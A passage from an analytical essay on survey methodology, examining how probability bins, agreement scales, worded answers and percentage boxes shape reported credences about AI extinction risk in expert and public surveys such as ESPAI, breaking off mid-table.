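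Ordinary forecasters gained little from precision near zero. Friedman and colleagues took forecasts from 0 to 14% and rounded them to the midpoint of about 7%. This worsened the superforecasters' median Brier score by 32% but improved the median for all forecasters by 0.5%. The whole group's logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, improved by 7.5%. Many forecasters had apparently been too sure that events would not happen, and rounding corrected some of that overconfidence. Whether a wide lowest bin discards useful information about AI risk therefore depends on whether AI researchers judge small probabilities more like superforecasters or like other forecasters.

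The forecasts can't show whether anyone can distinguish 0.1% from 1 in 15 million. If an event's true chance is 0.1%, forecasting 2.5% raises the expected Brier score by only about 0.0006, and forecasting 1 in 15 million raises it by about 0.000001. The superforecasters' mean score was 0.093, so errors of this size would be too small to detect. The forecasts were also made an average of 76 days ahead, a much shorter horizon than for human extinction.

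Friedman and colleagues rounded the tournament forecasts after people had made them. Someone who sees only bins may answer differently from the start, as Slovic and Monahan's clinicians did. The tournament data therefore measure how much information bins remove, but not any bias they introduce.

### A survey of a Harvard audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. For a question about extinction or disempowerment from AI, adapted from AI Impacts, respondents chose from seven probability ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%.

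Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% bin. The AI researchers' median of 5% in 2023 lies on the border between the two lowest bins. Kestin and Soares give several reasons not to attribute the gap to a difference in opinion between experts and the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the two groups came from different populations. The Harvard question told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", which may have raised their answers. It also offered bins, whereas the earlier survey asked people to fill in a blank. AI had also advanced considerably in the more than two years between the surveys.

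Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, but the bins may have contributed. The seven bins are symmetrical around 50%, and only one covers probabilities below 5%. A respondent who treats them as steps from "no danger" to "certain doom" and ticks the middle one answers 40–60%. That bin's description as roughly a coin flip may also have attracted people who say "fifty-fifty" when they don't know. The 20–40% bin was described as "possible but unlikely", so someone who held that opinion without a number in mind would have reported a risk of about 30%.

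Kestin and Soares calculated means from the bin midpoints and got 50.5% before the talk. Random ticking would give an expected mean of 50%, the average of the seven midpoints. But the audience wasn't ticking at random. After the talk and discussion, which lasted about an hour, 54 of the 89 people chose the same bin again, whereas random ticking would have produced only about 13 matches. They may still have been consistently choosing a position on the scale rather than a probability. A split-ballot experiment, in which half the audience typed a number, would have shown how much the bins affected the answers.

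The before-and-after comparison is less vulnerable to this problem, since people used the same bins both times. After the event, the median moved to the 60–80% bin and the mean rose to 56.9%. But using midpoints also distorts changes at the low end. A move from 4% to 6% would count as a rise of ten percentage points, from 2.5% to 12.5%, while a move from 1 in 15 million to 4%, a 600,000-fold increase, would count as no change.

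## Agreement scales, worded answers and strength of feeling

In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey argued that the strength of a belief is not the intensity of the feeling that goes with it, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". People are almost certain that the floor will hold them, but feel nothing about it. They may also lie awake over a medical test that will very probably come back clear.

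Many surveys about AI ask how strongly people agree with a statement such as "AI could cause a catastrophe", on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Someone may tick "strongly agree" because they think a catastrophe is likely, because they think it is unlikely but are quite sure it is possible, because they want the subject to get more attention, or because they are frightened.

### Reading belief from action

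Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right, sets off along it, and then sees someone across the fields who could give directions. The surer the traveller is of the road, the shorter the distance they will walk to ask.

Let r be the value of taking the right road, w the value of taking the wrong one, and c the cost of the longest detour the traveller would accept. Asking is worth r − c. Carrying on is worth pr + (1 − p)w, where p is the traveller's credence that the road is right. At the longest acceptable detour the two are equal, so

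p = 1 − c / (r − w).

If the wrong road wastes an hour and the traveller would spend at most six minutes asking, p is 1 − 6/60, or 90%. The result is the same whether the traveller is calm or anxious.

Betting works in the same way. Ramsey thought it was a basically sound measure of belief, but he saw several problems with it. An extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may change someone's opinion.

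With a bet on extinction, there would also be nobody left to collect the winnings. A researcher could get round this by paying a respondent $100 now in return for a larger sum in 25 years if humanity still exists. Ignoring ordinary interest, a respondent with credence p in extinction by then should agree to repay up to 100 / (1 − p) dollars, which is $102.04 for a credence of 2% and $100.10 for 0.1%. A difference of 0.08 percentage points in the yearly interest rate would hide this gap, so the bet can't distinguish the two credences in practice.

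Actions also depend on what people value. Someone who refuses to fly may think a crash is fairly likely, or may know that it is very unlikely and dread it anyway. Ramsey's formula gives p only if the researcher already knows r and w, so he devised a way to measure values from choices. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading of degrees of belief and treated them instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people choose whatever has the highest expected value. On this view, a person's credences are the numbers that make their choices consistent with one another. If the choices are inconsistent, there may be no exact credence for a survey to measure.

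### What a share of agreement leaves open

Someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% can both honestly agree that AI "could" cause one. Anyone who puts the probability above zero should agree if they take "could" literally, but many people take it to mean a serious prospect, and they differ on how probable something must be to count as serious.

The share of people who agree therefore does not determine the average or median credence. In each of these invented groups of 100 people, exactly 36 agree.

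| What the 100 people believe | Mean credence | Median credence |
|---|---|---|
| 36 believe 2% and agree, 64 believe 0.1% and disagree | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| All believe 5%, and 36 of them think that is enough to agree | 5% | 5% |
| 36 believe 2% and agree, 64 believe 10% and disagree | 7.1% | 10% |
| 36 believe 60% and agree, 64 believe 10% and disagree | 28% | 10% |

In the third group, the people who disagree think a catastrophe is five times as likely as the people who agree do. This could happen if the 36 who agree read "could" literally and the 64 who disagree don't.

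The result would be a little more informative if everyone used the same cut-off. With a cut-off of 1%, agreement by 36% of respondents would put the median probability below 1% and the mean between 0.36% and 37%. With a cut-off of 50%, the median would be below 50% and the mean between 18% and 68%. But respondents don't report their cut-offs, and there is no reason to think they share one.

### How well agreement scales measure opinions

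Agreement scales cause problems even in surveys that don't involve probability. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, point out that people can disagree with "I am generally a happy person" either because they are unhappy or because they are always happy and find "generally" too weak. Similarly, someone convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe might disagree that it "could" cause one because they find "could" too weak.

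People also differ in what they mean by "strongly". Some use it to mean an extreme position on whatever the question measures, and others use it to mean certainty. A person who is certain of being neither happy nor unhappy may strongly disagree with the statement about happiness. A researcher who is certain that the risk from AI is small but real may strongly agree that AI could cause a catastrophe.

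Some respondents agree with almost any statement, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Saris and colleagues say that more than a hundred studies have found it, and they describe three explanations. Some people are agreeable by temperament. Others assume that the researcher believes the statement and defer to the researcher's expertise. Still others think about the statement only briefly, and people who do this tend to look for reasons why it might be true.

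Researchers usually detect acquiescence by reversing the statement. If half the sample reads that doctors "usually" discuss a treatment with the patient and the other half reads that they "rarely" do, the share agreeing with the first version should equal the share disagreeing with the second. This check is harder to use for small probabilities, because someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe can consistently agree both that it could cause one and that it is very unlikely to.

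As an alternative to agreement scales, Saris and colleagues tested item-specific scales, whose options directly answer the question. For example, interviewers ask how often doctors discuss treatments, with answers from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always", instead of whether people agree that doctors usually do so. The tests were part of the European Social Survey, which covers large samples in many countries. Respondents answered one version of a question in the main interview, and random groups of them answered another version about an hour later.

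Saris and colleagues then used a statistical model to split the variation in answers among people's opinions, their habits in using a particular format, and random error. Reliability is the share of the variation that is not random error. Once random error is removed, validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from opinions. Multiplying reliability by validity gives quality, the share of all the variation that comes from opinions. For the statement that doctors usually discuss treatments, reliability was 0.59 and validity 0.62, so quality was only 0.37.

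| Statement about doctors | Quality, item-specific scale | Quality, agreement with "usually" | Quality, agreement with "rarely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep the whole truth from patients | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| They treat patients as equals | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| They discuss a treatment before deciding | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

These figures are averages over 14 countries. The item-specific scale did far better on the second and third statements but worse than one of the agreement scales on the first. Saris and colleagues suspect this exception arose because respondents had no idea what their doctors were hiding from them. This is relevant to AI because a better scale can't much improve the answers of people who have nothing definite to report.

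In a ten-country experiment on people's jobs, quality was about 0.6 when people rated how true a statement was and about 0.8 with item-specific options. Only Belgium had the opposite result. In another experiment, on immigration, even an agreement scale with seven options did worse than an item-specific scale with four. Earlier, smaller studies had given mixed results, so these experiments are the best evidence on the question, and they clearly favour item-specific scales.

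Like a high correlation between two formats, though, a high quality score does not show that the answers are at the right level.

### Feelings that barely follow the probability

If people answer according to how alarmed they feel, their answers may hardly depend on probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, found that people preferred cash to a more emotional prize, such as a kiss from a film star, when they could have either for certain, but preferred the emotional prize when they had only a small chance of winning. Their preference shouldn't reverse if they simply multiply the value of a prize by the probability of winning it.

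The same study asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, as Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) recount in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%, so people would pay only 1.4 times as much to avoid a risk 99 times as large. To avoid a $20 fine, they would pay about 18 times as much when the chance was 99% as when it was 1%.

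This is awkward for Ramsey's method as well as for agreement scales. Paying $10 to avoid a 99% chance of a shock implies that the shock itself is worth about $10.10 to avoid. A researcher who knew this and saw someone pay $7 would infer a credence of about 69%, when the person had just read that the chance was 1%. (The two prices came from different people, so this is only an illustration.)

Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description, the median was $100 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $25 for 1 in a million. When the description emphasized how gruesome and painful the cancer was, the medians were $100 for the larger risk and $200 for the smaller one. This reversal could easily be chance, since the Harvard groups whose sizes they published had only 13 to 19 students each. But as Sunstein and Zeckhauser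 had predicted, students given the vivid description did not offer less to remove the smaller risk.

A study by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998) compared reactions to nuclear waste and to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into basements. People saw the waste as a greater threat even when the statistical risk was the same. Their outrage affected the threat they perceived about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. Human extinction is at least as upsetting as nuclear waste, so two people who seem equally alarmed by it could easily assign it probabilities three orders of magnitude apart.

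*Risk as Feelings* and similar work give emotion a central role in how people respond to risk, but *Valuing Money and Things* offers a simpler explanation for insensitivity to probability. People can easily combine a sum of money with a probability because both are numbers, but they can't do this with a kiss or an electric shock. If so, people may be insensitive to the probability of any outcome without a price, however they feel about it. Extinction is both frightening and hard to price, so either explanation would apply.

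In all these experiments the researchers told people the probability, so the results show that feelings and payments follow probability poorly, not that people misreport their own credences. But Windschitl (2003), in *Measuring and Conceptualizing Perceptions of Vulnerability/Likelihood*, warns that some respondents may treat even a 0 to 100% scale as a scale of concern. They could answer 60% for a hazard that worries them more than most hazards do, while believing that it will probably never happen. Replacing an agreement scale with a percentage box would not prevent this.

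### The case for words

Worded scales have advantages. Someone who only feels that something is "very unlikely" can say so without inventing a number. Worded answers can also be more stable. When Slovic and Monahan changed the range of probabilities on their form, the clinicians' percentages fell by half, but they still called about a third of the patients dangerous.

Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, compared worded answers such as "very likely" with numerical ones such as "80% chance" in three experiments. The worded answers changed more when the situation changed in ways that should have affected people's uncertainty. They also better predicted which of several uncertain options people preferred and what they intended to do. Windschitl and Wells suggested that asking for a number makes people reason by rules, whereas many everyday decisions are intuitive.

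*Investigating people's uncertainty without changing it* (Windschitl, 1996) tested that explanation directly in five experiments. Some people gave a numerical estimate before making a decision, some gave a worded one, and some gave none. If numbers changed how people think, the first group should have decided differently, but the experiments did not give the expected support. This doesn't undermine the finding that words predict choices better, but it leaves the reason open.

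Worded answers are also harder to interpret because they can change with how the alternatives are divided, as Windschitl found, even when the probability stays the same. If you hold 20 of the 100 tickets in a raffle, your chance of winning is 20% whether one rival holds the other 80 or 80 people hold one each, but it may feel better when no rival has more tickets than you. A worded answer about extinction might likewise depend on whether the respondent imagines one alternative, "we survive", or many different futures.

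In a later experiment, reported in *Which measures of perceived vulnerability predict protective intentions*, Stuart and colleagues (2023) told 909 Americans about an invented lung infection, then asked how likely they were to catch it and whether they would take steps to avoid it. The table gives the correlation between each kind of answer and people's intentions, which shows when worded answers do better.

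| What people learned about their risk | Worded scale | Percentage scale |
|---|---|---|
| Only what puts a person above or below average risk | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Also that the average adult had an 8% chance | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Their own percentage, from a chart | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Worded answers did better than percentages only among people who had seen numbers. Stuart and colleagues think that these people kept their percentages close to the figures they had read, even when those figures didn't match their own sense of the danger. There is no official figure to copy for extinction, so the closest comparison is the first row, where the two scales did equally well. AI researchers who have read other people's estimates may be more like the people who had seen numbers.

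Learning the 8% figure changed people's percentage estimates far more than their worded answers. The average percentage was 24% in the first group and 11% in the second, while the average worded answer was 2.7 in the first and 2.4 in the second, on a scale of 1 to 7.

A question about how concerned people were predicted behaviour best, with a correlation of 0.62 across the whole sample, compared with 0.51 for the worded scale and 0.41 for percentages. But concern was also more closely related to how severe people thought the disease was. This helps to explain why it predicts behaviour, since people protect themselves against things that are bad as well as likely, but it also makes concern a poor measure of credence. A politician who wants to know whether voters would support a law on AI may learn more from a question about concern, while an analyst calculating expected deaths needs a probability.

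Numbers are fairly clearly better than words for communicating a level of probability. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers and the two together in an experiment with 1,202 people. When readers saw numbers, with or without words, their interpretations were closer to a standard scheme and they distinguished low from high probabilities better.

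Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, add that printing a numerical range beside a word doesn't remove the word's vagueness. Phrases that fit the same probability can also give different impressions. "There is some chance that AI will kill everyone" and "it is doubtful that AI will kill everyone" could both describe a credence of 5%, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like reassurance. A respondent may choose between such phrases based on the impression they want to give.

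### Two surveys of AI researchers

The best-known agreement question about AI catastrophe comes from a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked whether it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems "could" cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The main sample had 327 active researchers, and 36% of those who took a side agreed.

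The statement contains two hedges, so a researcher with a credence of 2% could easily agree with it. Respondents had no middle option and were instructed to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree" if they leaned even slightly one way. The 36% includes both weak and full agreement.

People could also disagree for reasons unrelated to a low credence. Some objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people are responsible for how they build and use them. Others said they would have agreed if the comparison had been with something milder than nuclear war. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% underestimated how many researchers were seriously concerned about harm from AI. That conclusion about concern is fair, but it can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

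Differences between groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among respondents who said they belonged to an under-represented minority, 53% agreed. They may have thought a catastrophe was more likely than their colleagues did, or they may have used the word "plausible" for lower probabilities.

Michael and colleagues themselves suggest that the answers lie somewhere between belief and signalling. Someone may agree with a statement to challenge the prevailing view, or because a camp they identify with holds it. Political scientists call this expressive responding. In a well-known study, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans unlabelled photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and Donald Trump's, and asked which showed more people. About 15% of Trump voters picked the photograph of Trump's crowd, which was plainly smaller, and hardly any Clinton voters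 did. Those Trump voters were more likely showing whose side they were on than misjudging the pictures.

AI researchers may not give expressive answers as often as voters do. But the subject divides their field into camps, and they risk nothing by supporting a statement that nobody can check. Such answers could also affect percentages, since a person can type 50% or 0% to make a point.

Some of the press coverage dropped the hedges. The headline in Bove (2023), *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, kept the word "could", but IT-Online, using material from the company Atlas VPN, reported that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI "will cause" such a catastrophe. A researcher who gives that outcome a 2% chance agrees with the original statement but would firmly reject IT-Online's version.

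Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he emailed. He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements, but not to give their P(doom), a common nickname for a person's credence in an AI catastrophe.

In one survey, about 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This statement is about what researchers ought to do, so people can agree with it because they think a catastrophe is likely, or because they think even a 0.1% chance of one deserves somebody's attention. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

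A researcher who puts the risk at 2% and keeps hearing colleagues say 20% could sincerely agree with both statements without contradiction. Whether someone thinks a risk is overstated depends on their own estimate of it and on whose statements they have in mind, and the survey measured neither. Forty-two percent agreed with another statement, that human-level AI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", which combines a forecast with a judgment of importance.

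Field's comparisons between groups are more useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 1.6 for the statement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. On whether researchers should be concerned, the safety researchers averaged 4.7, the academics 4.0 and the people in industry 3.7. A habit of agreeing can't explain this, because the safety researchers agreed most with one statement and least with the other. They made up only about 9% of the sample, so their averages are rough, but the difference in attitude is large. That difference could correspond to credences of 50% and 5%, or of 5% and 0.05%.

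### Polls of the public

Pollsters often ask how likely an AI catastrophe is and offer answers such as "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not at all likely". These options concern likelihood, so they are closer to an item-specific scale than to an agreement scale. But people use such words differently for different events. Someone who would hardly mention a 5% chance of rain might well call a 5% chance of human extinction "somewhat likely" because it is much higher than it ought to be.

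In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for a number instead of a worded answer. The median probability they gave for human extinction caused by AI was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. A worded poll would show neither figure, and its result could change even if nobody's beliefs did. If everyone with a credence of 10% or more ticked "somewhat likely" or higher, a newspaper could report that most Americans think AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. If the threshold were 20%, at least half would choose a lower answer, and the newspaper could report the opposite.

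The numerical answers have the faults of other percentage questions, such as rounding and answers of 50% that mean "I don't know". The college graduates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also answered in percentages, and their median for extinction caused by AI was only 2%, though they were a different sample answering a different questionnaire. So a number is not necessarily a good measure of credence, but it shows readers how far apart the respondents are better than "somewhat likely" does.

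Even a percentage in a poll may be a share of people rather than a probability. *The AI expectations gap*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, reported that 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the company's own staff who responded. Someone could easily misreport the first figure as "Americans see a 39% chance".

The average credence among US adults would be 39% if everyone who expected the discovery were certain of it and everyone else were certain it wouldn't happen. Suppose, more realistically, that people "expect" something when they give it a probability above 50%. The average could then be anywhere from about 20% to 70% among US adults, and from about 46% to 96% among Anthropic's staff. These ranges overlap, so the poll doesn't prove that the staff's average was higher, though it very probably was.

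When almost everyone considers an event unlikely, the share of people who expect it is nearly useless as a guide to how probable people think it is. For example, the share of Americans who expect extinction would be 0% whether they all put its probability at 10% or at 1 in 15 million.

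## Surveys of AI researchers that vary the question

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the source of the widely reported 5%, AI Impacts asks AI researchers for probabilities instead of asking how much they agree with a statement. It randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions, so the survey contains several split-ballot experiments on experts answering questions about their own field.

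### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in October 2025. Grace wrote at the end of that month that the 2024 results were coming soon, and the AI Impacts website still said so in June 2026.

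In October 2023 the team emailed researchers who had published the year before in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They had 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. To attract people with varied opinions, they offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. People who worry about AI may still have been more likely to reply. That could bias the overall results, but it doesn't bias comparisons between randomly assigned versions of a question.

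Nearly everyone answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

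Near the end of the survey, each person also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this. The second added "within the next 100 years". The third asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause it. Most of the figures below come from the paper's preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

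| Question | 2022: people | 2022: mean (median) | 2023: people | 2023: mean (median) | 2023: share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 15.7% (5%) | 1,321 | 16.2% (5%) | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 655 | 14.4% (5%) | 41% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 162 | 20.5% (10%) | 661 | 19.4% (10%) | 51% |
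| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, one of five | 559 | 14% (5%) | 2,704 | 9% (5%) | 38% |

The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016 too.

The median answer was 10% for the control question and 5% for the others, which overstates how much the answers differed. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 51% for the control question and 47% for the general question. A median reaches 10% once half the respondents answer 10% or more, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double it.

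The question about losing control of AI should get the lower answer, because that is only one way AI could cause extinction. Terrorists might also use AI to design a virus, for example. Yet the control question's mean was 3.2 percentage points higher in 2023. Given the spread of the answers, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points, so this one is unlikely to be luck. The gap was in the same direction in 2022, though the groups were much smaller. Support theory could explain it, since naming a specific danger may bring to mind arguments that "future AI advances" does not. The wording therefore does affect what AI researchers say about extinction, but here it multiplied the mean by only about 1.2.

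The time limit made even less difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower with "within the next 100 years" in the question than without it, and the difference could be due to chance. Researchers may think that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so within that time, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

### Dates that move by decades

Wording has a much larger effect on when researchers expect machines to outperform people. One group estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every task. Another group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

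| Survey | 10% chance: every task | 10% chance: every occupation | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the answers to the task and occupation questions were 69 years apart, and the gap was larger in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say they don't know the reason. The questions also differ in other ways. Only people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named and dated a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. After giving a late date for that job, they could hardly give an earlier one for all jobs. The largest group of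 jobs named was in computing and mathematics. Some people may also have been thinking of when employers would replace workers, although they were told to consider only whether machines could do the work.

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half estimated the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years from now. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away when people supplied dates and 34 years away when they supplied probabilities. The same kind of gap had appeared in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

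The published dates also depend on the analysis. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgment. If half of a group were certain that machines would reach the milestone in 10 years and the other half were certain it would take 200, the averaged curve would reach 50% after 10 years, while the average date would be 105 years away. So 2047 is the year when the average probability reaches 50%, which may not be the date a typical researcher had in mind.

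Gaps of decades are modest when expressed as probabilities. If the chance of reaching the milestone is the same every year until it happens, a 50% chance by 2116 implies a 10% chance by about 2037, which matches the published figures for occupations. It also implies a 16% chance by 2047, the year in which the figure for tasks is 50%. The wording therefore changed the odds by a factor of about five. By the same method, supplying dates instead of probabilities changed the odds by a factor of about 2.4.

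If effects of these sizes had inflated the answers about extinction, the 5% would reflect an actual belief of about 1% or 2%. That difference would matter a great deal to anyone using the figure, but it is much smaller than the factor of 750,000 in the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey. But the questions that produced these effects concern events that researchers consider fairly likely, so they don't show how much a change of format could alter estimates of a probability near zero.

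### What agreement between wordings proves

Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that the median of at least 5% is robust because four different questions produced it. This answers some criticisms well, since the figure doesn't depend on the phrase "inability to control", on the 100-year limit, or on whether the question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. It also means that a newspaper that reports 5% has not simply picked the most alarming version of the question.

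But respondents had to answer all four questions in percentages, so the answers share any distortion from the percentage box. The college graduates in the public survey would probably also have given similar answers to three similar questions in percentages, and no one could have inferred from that agreement that they would later answer 1 in 15 million. When AI Impacts asked for dates instead of probabilities, the result changed by a factor of two.

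Medians can also easily match when many respondents choose the same round number. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. So about 20% gave an answer of at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote 5. To move the median, a change in wording would have to push about 8% of all respondents below 5%, or raise 12% of them to 10% or more. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean of the five-outcome question fell from 14% to 9% while its median did not change.

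Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 AI researchers by Baobao Zhang and others, in which the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 2%, not 5%. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers just write 5% when they mean "unlikely", although Zhang's sample may have had different beliefs.

Not every change to a question changes the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Half saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI systems, and it made no detectable difference. The example contained no number, so this wasn't a test of anchoring.

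### One outcome out of five

The five-outcome question allows a rough test of partition dependence. An equal share is 20% when a question lists five outcomes and 50% when it suggests only two, extinction or no extinction. If respondents lean toward equal shares, they should give a lower probability to the worst of five outcomes than to extinction when asked about it alone.

The 2023 means fit this prediction. The mean answer was 9% for the "extremely bad" outcome and 16.2% for the general extinction question, a difference far too large to be chance. Dividing this 7.2-point difference by the 30-point difference between the equal shares gives the equal share a weight of 0.24, almost the same as the 0.25 for members of the Decision Analysis Society.

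That match is probably a coincidence. The same calculation for 2022 gives a weight of 0.06, because the means that year were 14% and 15.7%. The medians give a weight of zero in both years. The two questions also differ in many ways besides the number of outcomes, and some of these differences appear in the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Difference | Question on which it should produce the higher answer |
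|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" can include outcomes other than extinction and disempowerment | Five outcomes |
| Only the five-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist | Five outcomes |
| Some people may consider permanent disempowerment bad but not extremely bad | Extinction alone |
| Less advanced AI could also cause extinction | Extinction alone |
| The five boxes start at 0, so doing nothing leaves a zero | Extinction alone |
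| A list that includes good outcomes reminds people that AI may go well | Extinction alone |
| The extinction question comes later, after some people have answered questions about the dangers of AI | Extinction alone |

The top two rows show the most obvious differences in meaning, which on their own would make the five-outcome answers higher. The five-outcome means were actually lower, so something else must have outweighed these differences. The cause could be a tendency to divide probability equally among the outcomes, the zeros already in the boxes, the order of the questions or a mixture of these. AI Impacts could find out by asking randomly assigned groups about the same "extremely bad" outcome, with the same assumption, as one of two outcomes or one of five.

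If equal shares do attract answers with a weight of 0.24, the 2023 means correspond to an average credence of about 5.5%. The same method gives about 13.6% for the 2022 means, so it isn't a usable correction.

### Does "5%" mean something far smaller?

The blogger titotal applies the point about everyday percentages to ESPAI, arguing that respondents have probably just given other answers between 1 and 99. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe extremely unlikely but not impossible will therefore choose a number that feels low within that range, such as 5, and may then become attached to it.

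If titotal's argument is right, it affects the median much more than the mean. Suppose that everyone who gave an "extremely bad" outcome less than 10% in 2023 really believed the probability was 1 in 15 million. They made up 62% of respondents, so the true median would be 1 in 15 million. The mean would fall only from 9% to about 7.6%, because these respondents contributed about 1.4 points to it, assuming that those who answered between 5% and 10% mostly wrote 5% and those who answered less averaged about 1%. The rest of the mean comes from people who answered 10% or more, so titotal's argument would have to apply to them as well to lower it much further.

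#### Rounding to 0 or 1

Grace replies to the rounding objection that someone with a tiny credence would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers do seem to have given answers that low. The preprint reports that the middle half of the answers to the question with the 100-year limit spanned 19.9 percentage points. The most natural explanation is that they ran from 0.1% to 20%. If so, about a quarter of the respondents to that question answered 0.1% or less, and some of them typed a decimal. Hardly anyone typed a decimal when Bruine de Bruin and Carman asked the Dutch public about clouds. This weakens the claim that the percentage box prevents AI researchers from expressing small probabilities.

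If respondents had no number in mind to round, it is unclear what they meant by 5%. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) may have nudged them towards that answer. Before the extinction question, the half of respondents who supplied dates had to say when various AI tasks would have "a small chance (10%)", "an even chance (50%)" and "a high chance (90%)" of being feasible. Someone who had just seen 10% described as a small chance, and who thought extinction was less likely than that, could easily settle on 5%.

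Anyone could look for this effect, because Grace and colleagues have published the anonymized answers and AI Impacts released its analysis code in December 2024. Researchers randomly assigned the labels along with the form of the answer. If the labels matter, people who saw them should have given the answer 5% more often, and answers of 1% or below less often, than those who didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the half without labels had already typed at least a dozen percentages of their own, which according to titotal should also draw answers into the ordinary range. The two effects could cancel out, so finding no difference would prove little, but a large difference would be hard to explain unless at least one of them was real.

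#### The many higher answers

Grace points out that many researchers gave answers higher than 5%. If those answers are sincere, but people who answer 5% really mean less than 1%, then many researchers believe the risk is above 10% and hardly any believe it is about 5%, which she finds strange.

This is a strong objection to the idea that only the people who wrote 5 were confused. A gap in the middle of the distribution is possible, since researchers may find the arguments for AI risk either convincing or worthless, but there is no independent evidence for one. The objection is weaker if the scale affects everyone. If people shrank their answers halfway to 50% in log-odds, the odds they believed would be the square of the odds they stated. An answer of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, would come from a belief of 1 to 361.

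| Answer | Belief behind it |
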